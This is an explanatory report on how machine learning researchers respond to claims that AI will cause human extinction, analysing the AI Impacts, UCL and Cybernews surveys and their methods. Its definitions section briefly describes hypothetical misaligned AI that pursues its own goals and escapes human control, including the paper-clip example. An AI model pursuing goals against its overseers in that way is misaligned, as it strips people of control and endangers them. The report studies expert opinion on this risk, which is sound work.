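# How machine learning researchers and technical experts respond to claims that AI will cause human extinction

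## What counts as an extinction message, and what counts as agreement

For more than twenty years, a small group of researchers and writers has argued that a machine far more intelligent than people would cause human extinction. The best known are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Yudkowsky founded it under another name in 2000 to speed up the development of artificial intelligence. Within a few years he came to fear what such systems might do, and the institute's work shifted to making them safe. By 2024 its leaders had concluded that further AI development leads to human extinction by default. They shifted their effort to policy and public communication, and now call for an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI.

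Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) addressed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to "key decision-makers and regular people". Few of those readers can check the argument, so the reaction of people who build and study AI matters a lot. That reaction also bears on a disagreement among people who already fear AI. A review of the book on the blog Astral Codex Ten describes two camps. Incrementalists think a moderate tone preserves good relations with academia, industry and government. People at MIRI think the public is tired of cautious phrasing and might act if someone stated the case plainly. Evidence that blunt claims drive technical experts away would support the incrementalists, while evidence that many experts privately share the fear but avoid saying so would support MIRI.

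An *extinction message* is a public statement that AI may or will cause the death of all humans. It is a *hedged statement* when the speaker calls the outcome a risk or a possibility, or gives it a probability well below one half. It is an *unhedged claim* when the speaker presents the outcome as certain or expected, with little or no stated doubt. A *safety advocate* is a person or group that campaigns for measures against catastrophic AI risk.

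### The vocabulary of the argument

*Superintelligence* is an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Only 5.9% of the 103 researchers polled by the news site Cybernews in October 2026 thought one already existed, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the results.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) defines *misalignment* as AI systems pursuing goals that differ from human intentions, even though their builders meant well. In the standard example, a superintelligent machine told to maximise paper clip production eventually turns all matter, including people, into paper clips. Misuse is a separate danger, in which the system does something terrible because its user wants it to.

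*Loss of control* means that capable systems pursue their own goals and people can no longer stop them. It need not kill anyone. Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?*, a Wall Street Journal explainer, also mentions futures in which humans gradually cede decisions to machines or live on as something like pets. Loss of control is easily confused with extinction. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes Paul Christiano, who once led work on aligning language models at OpenAI, as seeing "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" very soon. Unlike the headline, Christiano's phrase also covers futures in which everybody survives but no human is in charge.

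*Recursive self-improvement* is the process in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, with less and less human involvement. The extinction warnings depend largely on this process, because the people issuing them do not think present systems could kill everyone. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, told CNN that "right now there's no risk of extinction". NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, also rates the risk from present models as low and worries about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement. A critic who shows that today's chatbots cannot kill anyone has therefore not addressed the warnings.

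Soares told CNN, in a report that Scripps News carried, that he fears an AI that could start from almost nothing and end up with its own nuclear weapons or something more advanced. The better reply challenges that leap. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, called this kind of appeal to an unfathomable superintelligence "handwaving". He accepts it in casual conversation or a debate, but wants a chain of physical evidence before anyone bases a law on it.

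*P(doom)* is the informal name for a person's own probability that AI causes extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. Grey and Segerie list figures from 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy down to less than 0.01% for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, and 0% for the investor Marc Andreessen. They explain that the figures are not directly comparable because many people give no timeframe, and "doom" means extinction to some and permanent disempowerment to others. They list Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, at 10–25%. When he gave 25% at an Axios event in 2025, he was describing the chance that things go "really, really badly", which does not necessarily mean that everyone dies. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of extinction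 within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", but also that nobody knows how to estimate it.

### Four wordings, from weakest to strongest

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence from May 2023, is the weakest of the well-known extinction messages. The table lists it with three later wordings, ordered by how strongly each links advanced AI to human extinction.

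| Wording | Probability | Date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk "should be a global priority" (Center for AI Safety, 2023) | None given | None | None |
| AI "could kill us all" (Coxon, 2026) | Possible, no figure | By the end of the decade | Unstated; his thread concerns self-improving superintelligence |
| "The most likely outcome" (Soares, 2026) | Likelier than any alternative | None in his words | Unstated; the present course continues |
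| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) | Certain, once the condition holds | None | Someone builds superintelligence |

The 2023 sentence ranks extinction risk as a priority without specifying how likely extinction is, so people who think it has a 1% chance and people who think it nearly inevitable can both sign. Its signatories include Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman, as well as Yudkowsky and Soares. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) went a little further than the sentence by putting the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War".

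Coxon's wording is more frightening but commits him to little. He wrote that those who build AI "earnestly believe" it might kill everyone before the decade is out. This reports other people's belief in a possibility, so it is a hedged statement by the definitions above. Hubinger, replying in public, put the probability at more than 10% "within the next decade". His window runs to 2036, several years past Coxon's, though the CNN report opens by merging the two into "within the decade".

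Soares's phrase is unhedged, since he presents extinction as the result to expect. The most likely of several outcomes can still have a probability below one half (40% against 30% and 30%, say), but few listeners will hear it that way. He also gave no date. Critics such as Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, object to this kind of vagueness; she told CNN that scientific claims must be falsifiable.

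The book's title is in one respect the most extreme of the four, because it leaves no room for survival, but it begins with "if". The text narrows that condition to a builder "using anything remotely like current techniques" and something like the present understanding of AI. Lawfare's discussion also takes the book's real subject to be what happens if engineers succeed. In the Cybernews poll, 52.4% of respondents thought that even artificial general intelligence, a machine that matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, still needs a fundamental breakthrough. If that breakthrough would be too new to count as "anything remotely like current techniques", those researchers could accept the book's claim and still think nobody will ever build the machine it describes.

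Yudkowsky and Soares write that "the default outcome is lethal, but the situation is not hopeless". A reader who trusted governments to stop superintelligent AI from being built could agree with the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and still reject Soares's claim that extinction is the "most likely outcome".

### Why a survey answer does not settle the title

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known figure for what AI researchers think, which comes from a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts. The median respondent put the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" at 5%. A critic of the book can cite that figure as proof that experts think extinction is unlikely, and a supporter can cite it as an admission of a one-in-twenty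 chance, but neither reading shows what researchers think of the claim in the book's title.

Write B for "someone builds superintelligence" and E for "everyone dies because of AI". The overall probability of E is then

P(E) = P(B) × P(E given B) + P(not B) × P(E given not B).

Suppose that AI short of superintelligence cannot kill everyone, so the second term is zero. One researcher, Anna, sees a 5% chance that anyone ever builds superintelligence and a 95% chance of extinction if they do. Another, Ben, sees a 95% chance that someone will build it and a 5% chance of extinction if they do. Each has an overall probability of 0.05 × 0.95, or 4.75%, and writes "5%" on the form. But Anna agrees with the title almost entirely, while Ben thinks humanity would very probably survive if someone built superintelligence.

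Anna's answer could also change a lot without any change in her view of how dangerous superintelligence is. If a year of rapid progress raised her estimate of B from 5% to 60%, her overall figure would jump to 57%.

To find out whether the field has more Annas or more Bens, a survey has to ask the conditional question. Grace and colleagues asked something close to it. They told respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then asked how good or bad the long-run result would be. The median probability for extremely bad outcomes, with human extinction as the example, was again 5%, and the mean was 9%. If most respondents had been Annas, their answers should have been much higher under this assumption. So the typical conference author in 2023 probably rejected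 the claim in the book's title, and not merely because superintelligence seemed remote. This remains uncertain because high-level machine intelligence may fall short of what the book describes. The survey's median respondent gave a 60% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans thirty years after reaching that level, so respondents who assumed the first were not necessarily assuming the second.

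The survey question also covers a broader outcome than extinction. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the newest round of the survey, stresses that the question includes permanent loss of human power as well as extinction. A respondent could therefore answer 10% without expecting anyone to die.

### Four kinds of agreement

"Agreeing" that AI could kill everyone can mean any of four things. *Belief* is giving extinction a more than negligible probability. *Worry* is thinking it deserves serious concern. *Endorsement* is publicly supporting a particular wording by signing, blurbing or repeating it. *Policy support* is backing a specific measure, such as mandatory testing or a halt.

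It is hard to name anyone who believes AI could cause human extinction but isn't worried about it, since hardly anyone admits to this. The closest example is one person's account of his former colleagues. Coxon, who left OpenAI, wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone, yet many at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes".

Coxon's own case shows that someone can be worried without endorsing a warning. He said that he first decided only to leave Anthropic. At that point he was frightened enough to give up his job but had not put his name to any warning. He also claims that many executives and senior researchers are still in that position, expressing fear in private but softening their wording for the press.

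Someone can endorse the extinction message without supporting a policy to address it. Altman, for example, signed the 2023 statement while his company went on building more capable systems. This was consistent with the statement, which proposes no policy. Signing it is evidence of how someone ranks the risk, but not of whether they would support the halt MIRI calls for.

Someone can also show one of the four kinds of agreement without showing the ones before it. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the US Defense Department's Joint AI Center, wrote a blurb for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in which he doubts that the current trajectory leads to extinction. He adds that his doubt may be a failure of imagination, and that the book's proposals for global guardrails "deserve serious consideration".

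Surveys also show that some researchers take the risk to be real but would not slow down AI progress. In Grace and colleagues' sample, 57.8% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. Asked which pace of AI progress would make them most optimistic for humanity's future, 65.3% chose the current speed or a faster one. If the people who answered the second question were representative of the whole sample, at least 23% of the sample must belong to both groups.

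### Who counts as an AI researcher

An AI researcher, in the broad sense, is a person who publishes or does technical work in AI or machine learning. Pollsters need a narrower definition. AI Impacts invites people who published at six leading venues, five conferences and a journal. In its newest survey, fielded in December 2024 and published in September 2026, the median answer to the extinction question rose to 10%. The analysis covers 1,580 respondents, and the three versions of that question drew 1,489 answers in total. But as Portfolio notes, AI Impacts thinks the survey probably under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at such venues. The median would therefore barely change whether all of Hubinger's colleagues shared his fear or none did.

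In the 2023 sample, academics and industry staff both had a median of 5%. The median was 10% among respondents who took their first degree in Asia, against 5% among those who took it in Europe or North America.

Cybernews used a broader criterion, including people who had contributed to any paper on AI, even a preprint. It had 103 respondents, so its percentages are rough. They also vary a good deal with the question. While 9.7% expected AI's long-run impact on humanity to be extremely negative, 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years.

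The effect of who is asked is clearest outside the profession. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience of an event at Harvard University nearly the same extinction question that researchers had answered in 2023. Before the event, the audience's median answer fell in the 40–60% band, roughly ten times the researchers' figure. The paper's first explanation is self-selection, since people who attend an event about AI risk tend to be worried already. The question was also worded slightly differently and asked more than two years later.

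Safety advocates also object that publishing in machine learning does not make a person an expert on extinction. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) gives this objection some support, finding that many AI experts, though highly skilled in their field, have had limited exposure to the core concepts of AI safety. In the 2023 survey, the median estimate was 9% among respondents who had thought a lot about the question and 5% among those who had thought little about it. An advocate will say that reflection raises the estimate, while a sceptic can answer that frightened people are more likely to think about the question. Grace and colleagues concede that their data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

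## The AI Impacts surveys: asking researchers for a probability of extinction

The 5% and 10% medians both come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace of AI Impacts led in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. She kept the questions almost identical from round to round, so the results can show whether opinion changed. She answered the main complaints about the survey's method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025.

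### The series from 2016 to 2024

In the first two rounds, AI Impacts invited researchers who had published at two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it expanded to six venues and tried to reach every author whose contact details it could find, around 20,000 people. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Grace's team announced the survey in advance, sent many reminders, and paid respondents $50 for about 15 minutes of their time.

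| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication venues | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Responses | 738 | 2,778 | 2,052 (1,580 analysed) |
| Response rate | About 17% | 15% | 10% |
| Median chance of extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Year by which machines have a 50% chance of outdoing humans at every task | 2060 | 2047 | 2042 |

The 2016 survey had a somewhat higher response rate than the 2023 survey, and its respondents also gave a median probability of 5% to extremely bad long-run outcomes.

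The 2024 column uses figures from Portfolio, which reports that AI Impacts dropped several hundred answers from people it had invited by mistake. The Czech technology site SMARTmania gives the same median and a mean of 18% in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Researchers gave these answers in December 2024, before *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out and before Coxon resigned, so neither the book nor the resignation can explain the rise from 5% to 10%, and the survey can't show whether they put anyone off.

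### What AI Impacts asked

Nearly everyone who took the 2023 survey met the subject twice. The *long-run question* was the conditional one, which took high-level machine intelligence for granted and asked how likely the result was to be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". At the end of the survey each respondent got one of three further questions, chosen at random:

- The *general question* asked for the chance that future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment.
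- The *control question* asked for the chance that this happens because people cannot control advanced AI systems.
- The *hundred-year question* was the general question with a deadline of a century.

About half of the respondents received the general question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2% from 1,321 people. The hundred-year question also had a median of 5%, and the control question had a median of 10%. Other researchers have since reused the general question. Kauk (2026) put it to 241 language models in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, though the models' answers are not evidence of what researchers believe.

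That last result is odd. Extinction caused by people's inability to control AI is one kind of extinction caused by AI, so it cannot be more likely than AI-caused extinction in general. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted himself, but AI Impacts assigned respondents at random, and the two groups should have held similar views. The control question probably drew higher estimates because naming a mechanism made the disaster easier to picture.

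Grace reasonably concludes from the similar answers that if one random group gives at least a 5% chance to extinction within a century, the whole population should give at least 5% to extinction at any time. But the same results suggest that the numbers are imprecise. Respondents gave 5% with a deadline and 5% without one, as one would expect from people who have a rough sense that extinction is "unlikely but possible" and turn it into a figure when asked.

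Wording affected the survey's timeline answers much more than its extinction estimates, which were 5% or 10% depending on the question. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines could do every *task* better than people, and others when machines could do every *occupation* better. The two questions are nearly equivalent, but respondents gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, almost seventy years later.

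### One in twenty, read two ways

A median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% can come from the same set of answers. For example, if ten researchers answered 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80%, their median would be 5% and their mean 16.3%.

The fifth and sixth answers are both 5%, so the median is 5%. The answers add up to 163, so the mean is 16.3%. Six of the ten answered 5% or more, and four answered 10% or more. The real 2023 results look similar. At least half of respondents gave 5% or more on every wording of the question, and between 37.8% and 51.4% gave 10% or more, depending on the wording.

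Two researchers, who answered 40% and 80%, account for most of the gap between the median and the mean. Their answers make up 120 of the 163 percentage points in the total. Without the 80% answer, the mean falls to 9.2% and the median doesn't change. People who quote the mean as the view of "the average AI researcher" are therefore mostly reporting the views of a worried minority.

Six of these ten researchers put the risk at 5% or higher, and six put it at 5% or lower, because the two who answered exactly 5% count in both groups. A safety advocate can therefore say that most of them see a real risk, while a sceptic can say that most of them think catastrophe very unlikely. Any survey with a median of 5% allows both claims, since at least half of its answers must be 5% or higher and at least half must be 5% or lower.

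The remaining dispute is whether 5% is a lot. Grace thinks it is. In IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024), a reporter asked her whether the figure was good or bad news, and she called it "totally bad news". In the same article, Jon Marler of the security company VikingCloud complained that people worry about AI taking over the world while few ask what happens to the business data they feed into it. His complaint is compatible with accepting the 5% figure.

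In the 2023 survey, more than half of the respondents who gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, still thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Of all respondents, 68.3% thought good outcomes more likely, and 48% of these optimists gave at least 5% to extremely bad outcomes. Optimists who gave at least 5% were therefore about 33% of the whole sample, and everyone who gave at least 5% made up 57.8%.

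The example of the ten researchers can also help explain the median's rise to 10%. Suppose the two who answered 5% change their answers to 10% and nobody else changes theirs. The median rises from 5% to 10%, but the mean only rises from 16.3% to 17.3%. Something similar may have happened between 2023 and 2024, when the median on the general question doubled and the mean rose from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median often stays at one round number and then jumps to the next. Since the mean rose by only about two points, it would be misleading to say that researchers' fear of extinction doubled.

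### Whether worried researchers answer more often

AI Impacts got no response from 85% of the people it contacted in 2023 and 90% in 2024. If researchers who fear AI are more likely to respond, the medians are too high.

A low response rate doesn't by itself show that the respondents were unrepresentative. Grace points to an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26% and predicted about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. The 2023 survey's rate was somewhat higher than that prediction. The results would be skewed if the people who didn't respond think differently from those who did, and Grace offers several checks on this.

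The subject of extinction did not drive large numbers of people away from the 2023 survey. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the final page. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, but they could see only the first three pages, of which only the third mentions extinction.

That does not cover any researchers who recognised the organisers and deleted the email. In 2022 Grace sent invitations under various logos and affiliations, including Oxford, MIRI, AI Impacts and none, and saw no systematic difference in who replied. She was trying to raise the response rate and kept changing other things too, so she does not claim this was a careful experiment.

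Her best check is that respondents who had thought little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as respondents overall. They had discussed the subject a few times at most, so fear of such machines probably didn't lead them to take the survey. Only 10.3% of respondents called the subject a particular interest. Committed safety advocates therefore aren't producing the 5% median, even if they answer more often than their colleagues.

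The check is less useful for the opposite possibility, that researchers who find the whole subject silly refuse to take part. Grace knows of a few people who declined because of their opinions. In 2024 she gave non-respondents a link where they could explain why they hadn't taken part. Only 12 did so, and two of them mentioned fears about the effects of such research, such as encouraging people who want to slow AI down. She thinks opinion might explain about 10% of refusals at most.

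If 10% of the people who didn't answer in 2023 stayed away because of their opinions, and all of them would have put the probability of extremely bad outcomes at zero, they would make up 8.5% of everyone contacted. If the other 91.5% resembled the actual respondents, the share giving at least 5% on the long-run question would fall from 57.8% to 52.9%, still a majority. If one in six nonrespondents stayed away for this reason, as two out of twelve would suggest, the share would fall to 49.6%. It is therefore a bit uncertain whether *most* researchers see at least a 5% chance of such outcomes, but much clearer that a large share do.

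Other differences between groups seem to matter less. Grace and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates. Women responded at about two-thirds of the base rate and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they made up only around a tenth of the people contacted. Researchers with a first degree from Asia gave higher extinction estimates and responded less often than average, which lowers the overall figure.

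These checks concern the 2023 round. Between 2023 and 2024, the response rate fell from 15% to 10% while the median estimate doubled, and a change in who answered could explain part of the increase. It is also plausible that researchers changed their minds, because the 2024 respondents expected human-level machines five years sooner than the 2023 respondents did.

### Whether 5% means one in twenty

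Another objection is that the answers may be unreliable even if the sample is fine. A researcher who isn't used to stating probabilities might think "almost certainly not" and enter 5% because it seems small, when a more careful answer would have been one in a million.

There is some evidence that the way the question is asked affects the answers. AI Impacts cites a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues that gave respondents examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for extinction probabilities in the form "1 in X". The answers were nearly a million times lower than under ordinary prompting. The same shift would turn an answer of 5% into roughly 1 in 20 million, which few people would consider a reason for concern.

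Grace replies that someone whose real estimate is one in a million would round it to 0% or 1%, and that it is hard to see why they would answer 5%. Many respondents answered 10% or 50%, and she argues that it would be strange if they had also meant something minuscule. As far as she knows, researchers have seen the effect only once.

This is a good defence of the ordinary reading of "5%", but it doesn't show that a percentage box measures people's real beliefs better than the lightning format does. A box that accepts anything from 0 to 100 might raise answers, and a list of freak accidents might lower them. People who have never thought about the question may not have a settled belief to measure. Grace herself treats the forecasts as rough estimates and lists the inconsistency of expert predictions among the survey's most serious weaknesses.

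The order of the questions is less of a concern. Reading about AI helping dictators may well make a person readier to imagine extinction a few minutes later, but only half of the respondents answered questions about everyday risks before any mention of extinction. The long-run question also came well before the final set, and its median answer was 5%, the same as for the general question at the end. The two questions differ slightly, so this comparison is only suggestive.

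### The effective altruism objection

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* discussed the 2023 survey in the context of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use resources to do the most good and has come to treat AI as a threat comparable to nuclear weapons. Critics told the magazine that this preoccupation distracts from harms AI already causes, including discrimination and damage to privacy and labour rights.

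One suspicion is that the organisers might shade their questions to please funders who already believe in the danger. Grace answers that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so the organisers have little reason to please anyone. She adds that much of the money goes to respondents, and argues that it would be peculiar to spend $100,000 on reducing bias in the sample and then put the bias back on purpose. She can also point out that the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the nearly identical 2016 survey after peer review.

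That deals with tampering, but a funder who wants extinction on the agenda can still put it there by paying someone to ask about it. Researchers who are asked for the probability of human extinction will give some number. When a different survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers let respondents name their own main concern, only 3% named existential risk, according to Portfolio.

AI Impacts' own results give considerable support to critics who prioritize present-day harms. In the 2024 round, 83% of respondents said that false information such as deepfakes deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, and 77% said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion. The figure for a powerful AI with badly set goals was 46%. Grace and her colleagues published these results alongside the extinction figures.

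The word "exaggerates" is fairest when applied to how people shorten the result. Grace concedes that nobody can tell how much of a respondent's 5% is for literal extinction and how much is for disempowerment. She says the share for extinction may be low, since some respondents wrote in disasters that people would survive. She accepts that "risk of extinction" can be a misleading label for what they had in mind.

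### A panel that asks about deaths

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, avoids part of this ambiguity. It collects specific numerical predictions about AI from experts, experienced forecasters and the general public, then measures their accuracy over time, according to a Greek version of a Bloomberg article on Insider.gr. In late spring 2026 the institute asked for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population.

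This event is broader than extinction but narrower than the AI Impacts category. Anything that kills everybody also kills 10% of people, so a consistent forecaster cannot give extinction a higher probability than this event. But if machines took permanent control and nobody died, AI Impacts would count that as a catastrophe and the institute would not. A gap between the two surveys' results could therefore come entirely from respondents who worry more about disempowerment than death.

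Bloomberg calls the institute's polling the best attempt it knows of to answer whether AI will kill us all. The article's answer is "probably not", though it adds that the odds are still worryingly high. This is much less certain than the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which the article describes as the most extreme form of the warning.

The Forecasting Research Institute also asks conditional questions, which help separate fear of powerful AI from doubts about whether it will arrive. In its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts gave roughly a 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two more of the eight largest democracies will slide into authoritarianism by 2040. The condition matters because, according to Portfolio, the median expert on the institute's panel expects far less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do.

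The institute can check forecasts about next year's benchmarks or regulations, but no one will be left to check a correct forecast of extinction. A forecaster's record on short-term questions may not carry over to extinction, though relying on it is probably safer than trusting people with no record at all.

### How many expect extinction

A researcher who agrees with an unhedged claim should, at the least, put the probability of extinction above one half.

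In the 2024 round, 26% of respondents gave a probability of 25% or more across the three versions of the extinction question, so at most 26% could have thought extinction more likely than not. The real share must be much smaller, unless none of these respondents answered between 25% and 50%. It is smaller still if some of them were thinking of disempowerment rather than extinction.

For the claim in the book's title, the long-run question is a better test. Its 2023 answers had a mean of 9%, and 57.8% of respondents gave at least 5%. Let s be the share who gave more than 50%. Each of them adds at least 50 points to the total, and each of the other respondents in the 57.8% adds at least 5, so

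50s + 5(0.578 − s) ≤ 9.

This gives s ≤ 0.136, so at most about 14% of respondents can have thought an extremely bad outcome more likely than not, even assuming the machines get built. The true share is probably well below that, because it could reach 14% only if everyone else gave the lowest answer the figures allow.

In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania concludes from the 2024 answers that the field can't agree on anything. A quarter of respondents gave 1% or less, a quarter gave 25% or more, and some gave 100%. He is right about the spread, but the answers don't support every position equally. Confident dismissal and confident predictions of doom are both minority views in this sample, and most respondents are somewhere in between.

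Some respondents who gave low numbers could agree with Yudkowsky and Soares more than those numbers indicate. A reader commenting on Hanania's article pointed out that some optimistic forecasters are surely assuming that governments will ban or restrict the technology. Like Anna, they could accept the claim in the book's title and still give a small probability for the general question. But they should then have given a high probability for the long-run question, and few respondents did.

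The 2024 survey also asked respondents which global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years. A slower pace was chosen by 34%, and a much slower one by 9%, up from 5% the year before. More people preferred slower progress than gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 25% chance. If similar respondents answered both questions, at least 8% of the sample wanted AI to slow down while putting that chance below 25%.

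## Surveys that asked researchers what worries them and what they had read

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) asked AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The question did not mention percentages. Only 3% of the researchers named existential risk, and the team counted an answer as existential risk if the person feared catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI.

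*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) presents this as a corrective to the attention that safety advocates give to speculative, long-term dangers. Karanam goes further, answering the question in her title, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, with "our survey suggests not". She sorted most of the survey responses herself and published her article the month after *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out.

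### Whom UCL asked and what they said

The UCL team collected 43,325 papers posted between January 2020 and February 2024 in the AI sections of a large online archive. It emailed 99,516 of the papers' authors, chosen at random, and kept the survey open from 20 June to 22 July. It sampled a broader group than AI Impacts does, including scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it, though three-quarters of respondents said their job mostly involved AI. About 77% worked at universities or research organisations.

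O'Donovan and colleagues give a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 people whose answers they analysed are 4.3% of those invited. They did not pay participants, and they assume that the people who took part were unusually interested in such questions. A survey about AI's place in society might appeal most to researchers who already think about bias or jobs, which would make extinction rank lower among the concerns reported, but nobody has checked whether this happened.

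Of the 4,260, 3,718 typed an answer about their greatest worry. The team read the answers and gave each one up to three labels from a list of 51. Some of the results were:

| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse (incorrect or inappropriate use) | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Public misunderstanding of AI | 5.4% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
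| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

Roughly 126 researchers named existential risk, which ranked sixteenth among the concerns. More named hype, and some of them were referring to messages about extinction. One complained that people treat AI as evil "as if we lived in a sci-fi movie". Another researcher, whose answer the team categorized under malicious use, wrote "I am not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself" and feared what people would do with much less intelligent systems.

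The ranking depends partly on how finely the team divided the answers. It counted "alignment and control" and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately from existential risk, while the AI Impacts question combines extinction and permanent disempowerment. Karanam accepts that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story" because of these separate labels. Together the three labels add up to 8.4%, about the same as misinformation, though the true share may be a little lower because one answer could carry several labels. Worries about how people use AI stay well ahead when their labels are combined too, with nearly 25% of answers mentioning malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use.

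Doubt about artificial general intelligence explains some of the low figure, but it can't explain most of it. In the UCL survey, 51% of respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. Even among those who agreed, only 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Hype was the main worry for 2% of those who agreed and 10% of those who disagreed.

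### Why so few named extinction when the median estimate was 5%

Naming a main worry is different from estimating a probability. A researcher might give extinction a 5% probability and be nearly certain that criminals will use AI to defraud people this year. She could then answer "5%" on the AI Impacts survey and "malicious use" on the UCL survey without contradicting herself. If every researcher answered this way, AI Impacts would report a median of 5% and UCL would report that extinction was nobody's main worry.

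Responses to the UCL survey varied greatly with how it asked about harms. When respondents could tick as many harms as they liked from a list, 77% ticked misinformation and 65% ticked the use of personal data without consent, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society*. Only 8.8% wrote about misinformation and 4.0% about privacy when they had to name one worry. The share who worry about extinction at all could likewise be several times the 3.4% who named it as their one worry.

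Some worries about extinction may also have been categorized as other concerns. If someone used AI to design a virus that caused human extinction, that would be malicious use, but AI Impacts' general question would count it too. Most answers about misuse were too vague to show whether respondents had extinction in mind. Karanam notes that few respondents described a specific use, and that the word "misuse" often left unclear who would do the harm and whether they would intend it.

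A safety advocate can still object that the two answers are hard to reconcile given the stakes. A 5% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, so someone who believed that figure and ranked worries by expected deaths would surely put extinction above privacy. Researchers might still rank privacy higher because people tend to worry about what they see happening or could do something about, and a long-term risk with no agreed remedy is neither. And if many respondents are not firmly committed to the 5% figure, as the AI Impacts results suggest, they may never have thought about what it would imply.

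O'Donovan and colleagues reject the probability question. They argue that it treats researchers as people with privileged access to the future, and that it hides the diversity and uncertainty in their views. They also point out that the organisation behind it focuses on existential risk. These are reasonable complaints about how the press uses a median, though AI Impacts also publishes the whole spread of answers. The UCL question, for its part, doesn't measure how strongly anyone feels. It gives the same weight to a researcher who is very worried about extinction and one who is mildly annoyed by hype, and it misses the worry about extinction entirely when that is a researcher's second-greatest.

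According to Tech Brew, 54% of the UCL respondents thought AI's benefits exceed its risks, 33% thought them about equal, and 9% thought the risks greater. In a survey of the British public, 28% thought the risks greater. But *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the first report on the UCL survey, reports that researchers think it more important for society to debate AI's risks than its benefits. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, in which 40.9% saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public.

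Tech Brew cautions that the survey closed before companies released reasoning models, which work through a problem in many written steps before they answer. The 3.4% figure therefore predates more than two years of rapid progress.

### The Cybernews poll of October 2026

Cybernews asked researchers about the greatest risk of the next ten years in a more recent but far smaller survey. Playtech reports that 37.9% of the 103 researchers chose human misuse of AI, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation. Another 28.2% chose structural effects, such as concentrated power and economic disruption, and 20.4% chose misalignment.

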